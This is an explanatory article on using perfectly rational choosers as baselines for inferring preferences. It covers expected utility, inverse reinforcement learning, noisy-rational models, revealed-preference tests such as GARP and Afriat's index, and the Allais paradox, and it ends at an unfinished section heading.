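# Perfectly rational baselines for inferring human preferences from choices

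## What a perfectly rational chooser is and how preferences are read from choices

A perfectly rational chooser is an idealised person with stable preferences and correct beliefs who always picks an option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the person wants an outcome; machine-learning researchers call it reward. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers use this idealised person to infer what real people want from what they choose. Because researchers cannot see wants, they need an assumption about how wants lead to choices, and the simplest is that people take the best option they have. They also use the idealised person as a baseline for comparison with models of people who make mistakes, have biases or are still learning what they like.

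Inferring people's preferences takes more work than recording their habits, but it helps predict what they will do when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has changed so little that past data show almost nothing about what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off. The accuracy of that forecast depends on the accuracy of the assumed link between preferences and choices.

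In machine learning, inferring preferences from choices is called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers collect demonstrations (recordings of a person doing a task), infer the reward behind them, and train a program on that reward. This is useful for tasks like scrambling an egg, which plenty of people can demonstrate even though nobody knows how to write down the right reward.

### The assumptions, one at a time

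Completeness means that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some pairs of options make this hard to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people in the world learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security and no political freedom. Such a person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference as whatever the person chooses, since everybody ends up doing something. An observer who uses this definition will sometimes record a preference where the person had none.

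Transitivity means that someone who likes coffee at least as much as tea, and cocoa at least as much as coffee, also likes cocoa at least as much as tea. The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose someone has the first two preferences but strictly prefers tea to cocoa. They start with tea, swap it for coffee, swap that for cocoa, and then pay a penny to get the tea back. They end up with the tea they started with and a penny less, even though every trade agreed with their preferences.

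If a person's preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, an observer can assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, describes a woman, Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that increases up the page is a utility function. An option's utility marks its place in Jill's ranking, and nothing here implies that utility is a feeling or something she pursues.

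Economists also assume that preferences stay fixed while the observer is watching and do not depend on how the options are worded. Experiments have found evidence against both assumptions. Part of the problem is that the options are described too vaguely. Hardly anyone has a fixed preference between "coffee" and "beer", but most people have one between coffee with cereal at 7 a.m. and beer with cereal at 7 a.m., so the observer describes the options more fully. But if the descriptions draw too many distinctions, the theory no longer rules anything out. If "cocoa when the alternative is tea" and "cocoa when the alternative is coffee" count as different things, the person in the money pump did not violate transitivity, and nobody could. The observer therefore has to rule out some distinctions, and cannot work out which ones from choice data alone.

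Correct beliefs matter because people choose among the options they think they have. A person who prefers tea will pour coffee if they wrongly believe the teapot is empty, and an observer who knows the pot is full will then conclude that they prefer coffee.

Most choices also have uncertain results, so the person needs a way to rank gambles. The perfectly rational chooser ranks them by expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

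EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is an option, o is one of its possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given a. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summarizes the choice rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

Jill's line numbers don't work for this because they only give the order of the outcomes, and averages also depend on the distances between them. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But she could just as well have numbered the top line 10 instead of 5, and then the second flip would average 5 and look better. Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found a way to measure the distances with gambles. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer them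 a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they like it exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. The zero point and the unit are conventions, like those of a thermometer, so nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether one person wants Cardiff more than another person does.

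### Choices that lead to further choices

Real decisions come in sequences, and today's option may be worth taking only for what it makes possible tomorrow. The standard description is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the person can be in, the actions open to them in each state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that this leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor is the weight on a reward that arrives one step later. (Economists often write it β, a letter that has another job below.)

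The value V(s) of being in a state, for someone who chooses perfectly from there on, satisfies Bellman's equation:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) }

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. V appears on both sides of the equation, but when γ is below 1 exactly one V solves it, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess converges to that solution. The quantity inside the braces, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of an action including its consequences. The perfectly rational chooser takes the action with the highest Q.

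Suppose one action brings a reward of 5 now, and another brings 6 one step later. A person with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at 5.4 and waits. A person with γ = 0.8 values it at 4.8 and takes the 5. Both are perfectly rational, because steady impatience of this kind is a preference like any other.

The model of a perfectly rational chooser also assumes unlimited computation to solve Bellman's equation. A situation with six continuous variables has a million states even if an analyst divides each variable into only ten steps. Unless the problem has special structure to exploit, the number of operations in one round of a standard solution method grows with the cube of the number of states, which comes to about 10^18 here. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this as a reason to doubt that the model describes people, since many everyday problems are too hard for anyone to solve exactly.

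The remaining assumption is that the person always takes the action they have worked out to be best. Unless actions tie, each state has a single best action, so a perfectly rational chooser does the same thing every time they are in that state, and so does everyone who shares their preferences. But as Rawat and Rust point out, people who appear to the observer to be in the same state typically do different things. Taken literally, the model therefore gives most real data sets a probability of zero.

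Few economists take the model of a perfectly rational chooser literally. Some think that its rules about preference hold well enough and that departures from them are unsystematic noise. Many others, according to *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, regard the rules more as "a point of comparison" than as a guide to reality. Psychologists have also documented departures that lean consistently one way. Whether departures are noise or have a direction matters a great deal when inferring preferences from choices.

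### Running the rule backwards

If a person always takes the best option, each choice implies that the option they took is at least as good, by their lights, as every option they passed up:

u(chosen) ≥ u(every other available option)

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show what such inequalities rule out, using the example of a room with a rug and a goal on the far side. A person compares two routes for a robot, one across the rug and one around it, and picks the one around. That eliminates every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. The observer learns nothing about the goal, because both routes end there. If the person instead demonstrates a route, the observer can compare it with every route the person might have taken, including ones that never reach the goal, and can also eliminate the reward functions on which reaching the goal is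 bad. A demonstration is more informative because the person has rejected more options, but it is also riskier to interpret because the observer has to guess what those options were.

The inequalities can also contradict one another. No utility function fits someone who strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Economists use Afriat's test to check shopping data for such cycles.

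The inequalities do not determine a unique utility function. One reason is that they require only that the chosen option be at least as good as the alternatives, so a function that gives every outcome the same utility satisfies all of them, whatever the person did. Under that function, the person is indifferent between all outcomes, so any behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning and set out to characterise the set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. That set always includes the constant function. Any method that returns a single answer needs a further principle for choosing from the set.

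Even if the observer rules out the constant utility function by assumption, choices between certain outcomes reveal only the order of preferences, not their strength. Choosing tea over coffee fits utilities of 2 and 1 as well as it fits 1,000 and 1. Choices between gambles also reveal relative strength, as in the holiday example, provided that the person makes no mistakes. When the person does make mistakes, a case that *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) discusses, the observer has to model the lottery's randomness and the person's errors together.

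Sequences of decisions add further ambiguities. Someone who takes 5 now over 6 later may have a discount factor of γ = 0.8. Or they may have γ = 0.9 and value the later outcome at only 5.5, which discounts to 4.95. Economists often deal with this by assuming they know γ in advance. A subtler ambiguity, called potential shaping, arises when each state is given an arbitrary bonus. At each step, the person gains the discounted bonus of the state they enter and loses the bonus of the state they leave. Along any path, these gains and losses cancel except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state. The best behaviour therefore stays the same, and no record of it can show whether the bonuses are part of what the person wants.

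This would not matter if the observer only wanted to describe behaviour in the same environment. But Rawat and Rust show that reward functions that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour when actions lead to different states. Predicting behaviour after such a change is the reason to infer preferences rather than just record habits.

### Allowing for mistakes

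The usual repair for the zero-probability problem is to let the person choose better options more often without always choosing the best. In the noisy-rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model, the probability of an option is

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / Σ exp(β × u(b))

where the sum runs over all available options b. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 utility has no influence and the person picks at random. Between two options whose utilities differ by 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. As β goes to infinity the mistakes vanish, and, as Jeon and colleagues note, the formula collapses back into the inequalities above. For sequences of decisions one puts Q(s, a) where u(a) stands. The modeller must then also settle whether the person expects to slip in future: some models compute Q as if every later step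 will be perfect, and others build the later noise into it.

Why exponentials? Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an argument that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the gap in their utilities, and not on what else is on the menu. With three options, the odds of tea over coffee times the odds of coffee over cocoa must equal the odds of tea over cocoa. So adding gaps has to multiply odds. If better options must also get higher probability, only an exponential function will do. (Other routes to the same formula start from reasons for choosing that the observer cannot see, or from the principle of maximum entropy.)

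With only two options on the menu, the argument can't single out one rule, because any rule under which the odds rise with the gap passes the test. Its claim about the rest of the menu is also often false. Pitis imagines a language model picking among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The formula gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%, only because there are ten of them. An observer who sees a person pick one of ten near-identical teas over a single coffee can make the reverse mistake, inferring a liking for tea when the choice only reflects the number of teas on the menu.

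The noise in this formula also has no direction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list departures from rationality that do, among them loss aversion, anchoring on an irrelevant number, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. A low β makes a person's choices erratic, but it doesn't make them loss-averse. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the formula captures an inability to optimise, which is different from trying things out to discover what one likes. One could imitate this learning by letting β grow over time, but then β has to represent how the person learns as well as how erratically they choose.

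### Tea seven times in ten

Suppose a person is offered tea or coffee on ten mornings, under conditions that look identical, and takes tea on seven of them.

A perfectly rational chooser with a fixed strict preference would take the same drink on all ten mornings, so such a preference can't explain a mix of tea and coffee. Indifference can, because either drink is then a best option every morning. But indifference is equally consistent with zero teas and ten teas, and yields no prediction for the eleventh morning. Indifference plus a coin flip would predict an even split, but the coin flip is not part of the theory of rational choice. The observer could also insist that the mornings differed in some way that mattered to the person, such as a bad night or a cold kitchen. That may well be true, and it would make the choices consistent with perfect rationality, but it relies on reasons that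 nobody recorded.

The noisy-rational model handles the case easily. With two options the odds of tea over coffee are exp(β × gap), where the gap is the utility of tea minus that of coffee. Setting the odds to seven to three gives

β × gap = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

and a prediction: tea on the eleventh morning with probability 0.7. This is something the error-free model could not deliver. The person's lapses carry information about how strongly they feel, because people lapse less often when more is at stake.

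The equation has two unknowns, however, and the choices determine only their product. β could be 1 and the gap 0.85. β could also be 10 and the gap 0.085, which would describe a careful person with a faint preference, or β could be 0.1 and the gap 8.5, which would describe a very erratic person who badly wants tea. Ten mornings is a small sample (someone flipping a fair coin gets seven or more teas about 17% of the time), but ten thousand mornings would only fix the product more precisely. Pitis makes the general point that multiplying all rewards by some factor and dividing β by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a claim about the right β has no meaning until somebody fixes the scale of the rewards.

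For one person in one setting, this does little harm. The unit of utility was already a convention, and the product is enough to predict the next choice. If β is the same across choices, the observer can also compare gaps. If the same person chooses tea over water nine times in ten, the product for that pair is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the gap between tea and water is roughly 2.6 times the gap between tea and coffee.

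Problems arise when β may differ between situations. A person who chooses tea seven times in ten when tired and nine times in ten when rested might like tea more when rested, or might just be paying more attention. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) addresses a practical version of this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers. The standard practice is to use one fixed β for all the feedback. The paper proposes lowering β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias is likely to distort the judgement. That seems sensible, but it requires knowing where people are unreliable, and that knowledge has to come from something other than the choices β is used to interpret.

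A fixed β removes one ambiguity, the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward leaves a perfectly rational person's behaviour unchanged, but it makes a noisy person with the same β favour better options more strongly, which an observer can see. The ambiguity from potential shaping remains. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions produce the same noisy-rational behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a redistribution of reward among the states an action may lead to. Even unlimited data from a noisy person with a known β therefore cannot distinguish between such reward functions.

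### What the word "rational" applies to

One common use of the perfectly rational chooser is as an assumption about real people. The analyst of Danish car choices, or the programmer with a set of demonstrations, assumes that people choose well and infers what they want from their choices. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred preferences will be less accurate.

In other work, the perfectly rational chooser is the limiting case of a noisy choice model. A researcher fits the noisy model, then raises β until the noise is gone and checks how much predictive power is lost. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies this method to language models. Its "optimal planner" sets β to 10,000, which is perfect rationality for practical purposes. The alternative model has fitted parameters for impatience,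 short planning, imprecision, repetition and random lapses, and it predicted unseen choices better in three games that pit private gain against the common good. Since no people took part, the result supports the method of comparison more than any conclusion about human choice.

The idealised person can also be the source of the data. A researcher chooses a reward, writes one program that acts optimally for it and another that pursues it with a bias such as short-sightedness, and compares what an observer could learn from each. The first simulated person is perfectly rational by construction, whether or not the observer knows it.

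So how a person actually chooses is a separate question from how the observer assumes they choose. If a canteen always puts the coffee in front and the tea behind, a customer who takes coffee every day may prefer coffee, or may grab whatever is nearest, which is a systematic bias.

| | Observer assumes choice by preference | Observer assumes grabbing the nearest cup |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chooses by preference | Correctly infers that they like coffee at least as much as tea | Throws away good evidence |
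| Customer grabs the nearest cup | Credits them with a taste for coffee that they may not have | Correctly infers nothing about their taste |

When the assumption and the customer do not match, the observer's model is misspecified. The observer can assume too much rationality or, as in the top right-hand cell, too much bias. An observer who expects bias everywhere will attribute some choices to bias even when they reflect what people really want. Replacing the rational model with a biased one helps only if the customer has that bias.

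The daily coffees fit both models perfectly, so we cannot tell from them which model to use. Swapping the cups around would help, because the models would then make different predictions, but this works only because the observer has already narrowed the possibilities to two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as a customer who dislikes coffee and tries as hard as possible to get what they want least.

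## Shoppers on a budget: measuring distance from perfect consistency

Before inferring what someone wants, an observer can check whether any stable preferences would explain their choices. Shopping suits this check well because prices and total spending show which other baskets the shopper could have bought for the same money.

Paul Samuelson proposed the first version of the check in 1938. If someone buys basket x when they could have afforded basket y, economists call x "directly revealed preferred" to y. Samuelson's rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that the same person must not buy y on another day when they could have afforded x.

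Here is a shopper who breaks the rule. On Monday tea costs 2 a packet and coffee costs 1, and they buy four packets of tea and one of coffee. On Tuesday the prices have swapped, and they buy one packet of tea and four of coffee.

| | Cost of 4 tea, 1 coffee | Cost of 1 tea, 4 coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's prices | 9 (bought) | 6 |
| Tuesday's prices | 6 | 9 (bought) |

On Monday the shopper spent 9 on the basket with more tea when the other basket cost only 6, so they seem to prefer more tea. Tuesday's purchase implies the opposite. On both days they bought more of the more expensive drink, which is odd if their tastes were fixed, but reading a health scare about tea on Tuesday morning could explain the change.

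The weak axiom compares two baskets at a time, so it misses contradictions that only appear across three or more. Suppose someone has 2 to spend each day. They buy tea for 2 when coffee costs 1 and cocoa 3, then coffee for 2 when cocoa costs 1 and tea 3, then cocoa for 2 when tea costs 1 and coffee 3. No two days contradict each other, because each day one of the other drinks cost more than 2. Together, though, the purchases imply that they prefer tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea.

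The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) covers loops of any length. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) defines a violation as a chain of directly revealed preferences that leads back to the basket it started from and has at least one strict step. A step is strict when the rejected basket cost less than the shopper spent. A loop without a strict step doesn't violate GARP, since the shopper may be indifferent between all the baskets in it.

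### Afriat's theorem

A finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that increases with the quantity of every good fits all of them. A function fits if it gives each basket the shopper bought at least as much utility as every basket that would have cost no more. Sydney Afriat proved this result in 1967, and Hal Varian put it into its present form in 1982.

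Without the requirement that more is better, a constant utility function would fit any behaviour. The requirement also explains the strict steps. If a rejected basket cost less than the shopper spent, they could have bought it and used the change to buy a little more of everything, so they must strictly prefer the basket they bought.

It is easy to see why a shopper with such a utility function never violates GARP. Utility cannot rise from one basket to the next along a chain of revealed preferences, and it falls at every strict step, so a loop with a strict step would leave a basket with less utility than itself. The other direction is harder. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out the condition that connects the two. GARP holds exactly when an analyst can find a number U for each trip and a positive number λ for each trip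 such that, for every pair of trips i and j,

U(i) ≤ U(j) + λ(j) × (cost of basket i at trip j's prices − spending on trip j)

U(i) stands for the utility of the basket from trip i, and λ(j) for the value of one more unit of money on trip j. For the tea and coffee shopper, the bracket is 6 − 9 = −3 both ways:

U(Monday) ≤ U(Tuesday) − 3λ(Tuesday)

U(Tuesday) ≤ U(Monday) − 3λ(Monday)

No such numbers exist here, because each basket would have to be worse than the other. When they do exist, the analyst can use them to build a utility function directly. The utility of any basket is the lowest value of the right-hand side across all the trips.

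This function is only one of many that fit, so passing the test leaves open which preferences the shopper has.

### Scoring the contradictions

A single careless purchase in a year of shopping can make a shopper fail GARP. Afriat therefore also proposed a score that allows for small contradictions, called the critical cost efficiency index. The analyst picks a number e between 0 and 1 and counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e discards comparisons, starting with those in which the rejected basket cost nearly as much as the chosen one. The index is the highest e at which the remaining comparisons satisfy GARP.

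For the tea and coffee shopper, the contradiction persists as long as 9e is greater than 6. It disappears at

e = 6/9 = 2/3

because each rejected basket then costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither step is strict. In a loop whose steps differ in size, removing one step is enough, so the mildest step determines the score for that loop. A shopper with several loops gets the score of the worst one. There is one quirk, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out: the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails. This happens when a rejected basket in the loop cost exactly what the shopper spent, because the slightest reduction in e then breaks the loop.

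Economists often take a score of 2/3 to mean that the shopper wasted a third of their money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies a goal the shopper could have reached more cheaply, and it is unclear what that goal is when no utility function fits their choices. Even if the goal is just to own the same baskets, the score can misstate the waste. In Echenique's example, a shopper spends 1 on each of two trips and scores 0.8, which would mean 20% waste, but they could have saved 35% by buying each basket at the other trip's prices.

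Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend a more careful reading of the index. On this reading, there is some utility function under which the tea and coffee shopper never wasted more than about a third of their spending, but under every sensible utility function, they could have got the same utility for about a third less on at least one day. Echenique recommends this wording too, so the dispute is mostly about how loosely other economists have described the index.

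The Houtman–Maks index is instead the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, here one out of two. The money pump index is the share of the shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the inconsistency. A trader who bought each basket on the day it cost 6 and sold it to this shopper for 9 would make 6 on sales of 18, or a third. Afriat's index is the most widely used, according to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026). One reason is that it is easy to compute. For several of the other indices, no known algorithm is sure to stay fast as the number of choices grows.

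### Twenty-five choices by 1,182 Dutch adults

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known large study to use the index. Its participants were 1,182 adults from an online panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a random line on a graph and the participant picked a spot on it, which set how many points went into a blue account and how many into a red one. The slope of the line determined how many points in one account the participant had to give up for each extra point in the other. The computer then chose one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, participants received €0.25 for each point that counted in one randomly chosen round.

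This is the shopping problem with accounts in place of drinks. A cautious person buys some of both, and a person who doesn't mind risk puts everything in the cheaper account. GARP allows either choice and doesn't require people to maximize expected utility.

The average score was 0.881 and the median 0.930. About 23% of participants had no violations, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian once suggested for treating someone as close enough to a utility maximiser. A tenth of participants scored below about 0.68, roughly the tea and coffee shopper's score. People under 35 averaged 0.920, and those 65 or over averaged 0.843. Participants with more education and higher incomes also scored somewhat higher.

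Choi and colleagues then tested whether the scores were related to life outside the experiment. They compared the wealth of 517 households with the score of the member who handled each household's finances, controlling for income, education, age, occupation and family structure. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth, and other versions of the analysis gave between 15% and 19%. The estimate hardly changed when they also controlled for past income, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness or expected lifespan, but it fell somewhat when they controlled for results on a short reasoning test.

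They conclude that the experiment measures a general ability to make decisions. The link between consistency and wealth is striking for a 25-round task about coloured accounts, but the estimate is fairly imprecise, and the comparison cannot show that consistency made anyone richer. People used to managing money may find the task easier.

### Shoppers who choose at random

A score of 0.881 is hard to judge without knowing what someone with no preferences would get. Stephen Bronars suggested in 1987 that economists find out by simulating shoppers who pick a point on each budget line at random. These shoppers are the opposite baseline to the perfectly rational chooser. For Choi and colleagues' experiment, 25,000 simulated shoppers averaged 0.659, and every one violated GARP. About 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants.

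The tea and coffee prices would make a much weaker test. The two budget lines cross at three packets of each drink. A contradiction requires the shopper to buy more than three packets of tea on Monday, when tea is expensive, and more than three packets of coffee on Tuesday, when coffee is expensive. Someone who picks a point on each line at random does each of these a third of the time and both a ninth of the time, so random shoppers pass eight times in nine. Passing on these two trips would therefore be very weak evidence of consistency, although failing would still show that the choices were inconsistent.

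The test gets harder to pass with more trips but easier with more goods, even though choosing well among twenty goods is harder than choosing between two. Crawford and Tian prove that, for a fixed number of trips, the share of all possible spending patterns that violate GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows. Every loop needs at least one basket that leans heavily towards goods that were relatively cheap on another trip. This happens easily with two goods, but when there are many, most ways of dividing the money spread it thinly, and few lean heavily enough towards those goods.

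With price variation like that in American grocery data, more than 90% of shoppers who choose at random pass a ten-trip test once there are nine goods. Even with fifty trips, 95% pass once there are twenty goods. In the Dutch experiment, every random chooser failed the test on 25 budgets with two accounts, but 60% would pass with twenty accounts. Researchers can recover some of the test's ability to detect random choice by assuming that shoppers budget separately for groups of goods. With 24 goods and ten trips, assuming six groups of four lowers the pass rate for random choice from almost 100% to at most 7%. But a shopper might then fail only because they don't think in those groups.

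### Consistent people with poor judgement

A participant in the Dutch experiment who put every point in the blue account in every round would score a perfect 1, because their choices fit a utility function that counts only blue points. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points were more expensive, the participant could have had more points at the same odds by choosing red. About 2.5% of participants almost always put all their points in the same account.

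Choi and colleagues checked for this kind of mistake by combining each person's 25 choices with their mirror images, in which the two accounts and their prices were swapped. Someone who sees that the colours are irrelevant should be willing to make the mirrored choices too. Including them lowered the average score from 0.881 to 0.733. The test catches the blue-account participant because, unlike GARP, it relies on a judgement about what is worth wanting in this task. Surprisingly, the combined score did not help to predict wealth once they controlled for the original score.

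A systematic bias can be perfectly consistent. Choi and colleagues note that someone who judges every outcome against a fixed reference point will still satisfy GARP, and that people may look consistent because they follow a simple rule to avoid a hard calculation. In either case, an observer who assumes that a score of 1 means the choices reveal what the person wants will recover the bias or the rule instead. The test can reject the hypothesis that a person has stable preferences and acts on them, but passing it doesn't show that the person's choices reflect what they want.

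### Changed minds and slips of the hand

GARP also assumes that tastes don't change between purchases. If the tea and coffee shopper really did stop liking tea on Tuesday morning, both purchases may have been good choices when they were made, and the score of 2/3 reflects the change in taste.

Echenique shows that Afriat's index can fail to rank people by how much their tastes vary. In his example, Alice and Bob each have two selves, Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, with different tastes. Hyde shops in nine of Alice's ten periods, while Bob's two selves alternate. Bob is less stable, but at the prices in the example both score 0.8, because the index depends on the worst loop and ignores how often it occurs. The Houtman–Maks index avoids this problem. It gives Alice 0.9, since dropping one period makes the rest of her choices consistent, and gives Bob 0.5. In another of Echenique's examples, however,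 two selves with more different tastes produce a higher Afriat score, and he extends that criticism to the money pump index.

Experiments reduce the problem of changing tastes by fitting all the choices into one sitting, whereas shop purchases are spread over time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, studied two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. Combining a customer's spring purchases with those from autumn or winter lowered the consistency score by about 0.012 on average, against 0.009 for combining random halves of the same data. This suggests that tastes shift with the season (customers leaned towards vegetables in spring), but the difference is small, so seasons explain little of the inconsistency. Preferences may also change within a single sitting. In a 22-round experiment with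 the same customers, scores rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second, and the two halves seemed to reflect different preferences.

The index also has no model of error, so we can't tell from it whether a score of 0.88 is what an occasional slip of the mouse would produce. To address this, Choi and colleagues simulated people who all had the same utility function but chose by the noisy-rational formula, with β ranging from 0, which is random choice, to 1. Comparing real scores with the simulated ones gives a rough idea of how much noise would account for them, but only if the assumed utility function is about right, and the appeal of GARP was that it didn't require assuming one.

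A newer test by Cherchye and colleagues (2023) needs no utility function. It starts from the hypothesis that the person chooses randomly, and rejects it if their score is too high to be believable under random choice. Chen and colleagues used a version that keeps each customer's budgets and shuffles the shares they spent on each good among those budgets, thousands of times. A customer counts as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions score higher than the real choices.

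Raw scores can be misleading. The customers averaged 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but 77% of them counted as approximate maximisers in the experiment and only 23% in the supermarket. Some of that gap may come from steady habits. A customer who spends nearly the same share on meat every month will score well whatever order those shares are put in, which makes it harder for the test to detect maximising.

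### Is consistency a trait?

The same study casts some doubt on the claim that consistency is a general ability. Customers who scored high in the experiment were no more likely than others to score high in the supermarket on any of the four indices that Chen and colleagues tried. Those who passed the shuffling test in the experiment were also no more likely to pass it in the supermarket. But in a second experiment with 302 people, scores on three tasks with similar screens were correlated, with coefficients between 0.25 and 0.41. The consistency people show across such tasks may therefore come partly from how they handle budget lines on a screen.

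Measurement error could hide a real connection, because Nitsch and colleagues (2022) found that individual consistency scores have only moderate to poor reliability. They also point out that the theory's founders meant to test whether a set of choices could come from a preference ordering, and that using the result to grade people goes further. The Dutch link with wealth is still evidence that the scores measure something useful. But since it does not extend to buying vegetables, it is hard to call it a general ability to choose well.

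Researchers now give the same test to language models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave 25 budget decisions to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models, and all scored well above random choosers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such results vary with the prompt, the model version and the subject of the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise separates coherence about economic content from being unaffected by irrelevant details. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising inconsistency during training as well as testing for it.

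### Forecasting with shoppers who never contradict themselves

The model of a perfectly consistent shopper can be useful even when few people are perfectly consistent. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) uses data from an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average score was 0.870. The task was to predict each person's later choices from their first 35 choices and the prices they faced in the later rounds.

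Aguiar and Kashaev started with Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, and trained it further on 40,000 simulated shoppers. For each simulated purchase, a program drew a basket at random and kept it only if it created no GARP violation with that shopper's earlier baskets. These shoppers choose randomly, like those in Bronars's test, but without contradictions, and they share no particular tastes with the real participants. The extra training still reduced the error in predicting the next choice by 31%, and the error over the next five to fifteen choices by 17–18%.

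Those figures compare the model with the same model before training, so they include any improvement that came just from training on examples of people spending a fixed budget at changing prices. They also measure prediction, which does not require the model to infer anyone's preferences correctly. But the result shows that a rule most people break can still help predict what they will do next. Real shoppers contradict themselves often enough to fail an exact test of consistency, but they respond to prices in much the same way as perfectly consistent shoppers.

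## Choices between gambles: expected utility against richer models

A shopper can satisfy GARP with any stable tastes, including unusual ones about risk. Expected utility theory is stricter because it fixes how a person combines outcomes with their probabilities. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many people find natural but no expected-utility maximiser would make.

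Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets. The person first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| B | nothing | 5 million | 1 million |
| C | 1 million | 1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people take A, because they would hate to miss out on a guaranteed million. Many of the same people then take D, because an 11% chance of winning feels much like a 10% chance, and 5 million is a lot more than 1 million.

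Set the utility of nothing at 0 and that of 1 million at 1, and let v be the utility of 5 million. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers A to B must have

1 > 0.10 × v + 0.89, so v < 1.1

and one who prefers D to C must have

0.10 × v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No number is both below and above 1.1, so no utility function fits both choices. Caution alone doesn't cause the conflict, since expected utility allows a cautious person to take A and C and a bold person to take B and D.

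The table shows where the conflict comes from. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they add equal amounts to both sides and cancel. If we ignore them, the two choices are identical. Ignoring them relies on a principle economists call branch independence. If two gambles share a part, replacing that part with the same thing in both should not change which one the person prefers. This principle follows from a more general axiom, independence, under which someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after mixing both with a third in the same proportion. Ranking gambles by an average is justified only if independence holds.

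An observer who saw only the choice of A would conclude that 5 million is worth less than 1.1 times as much as 1 million to this person, and would wrongly predict C. An observer who saw only the choice of D would conclude the opposite and wrongly predict B.

### Expected value, expected utility and prospect theory

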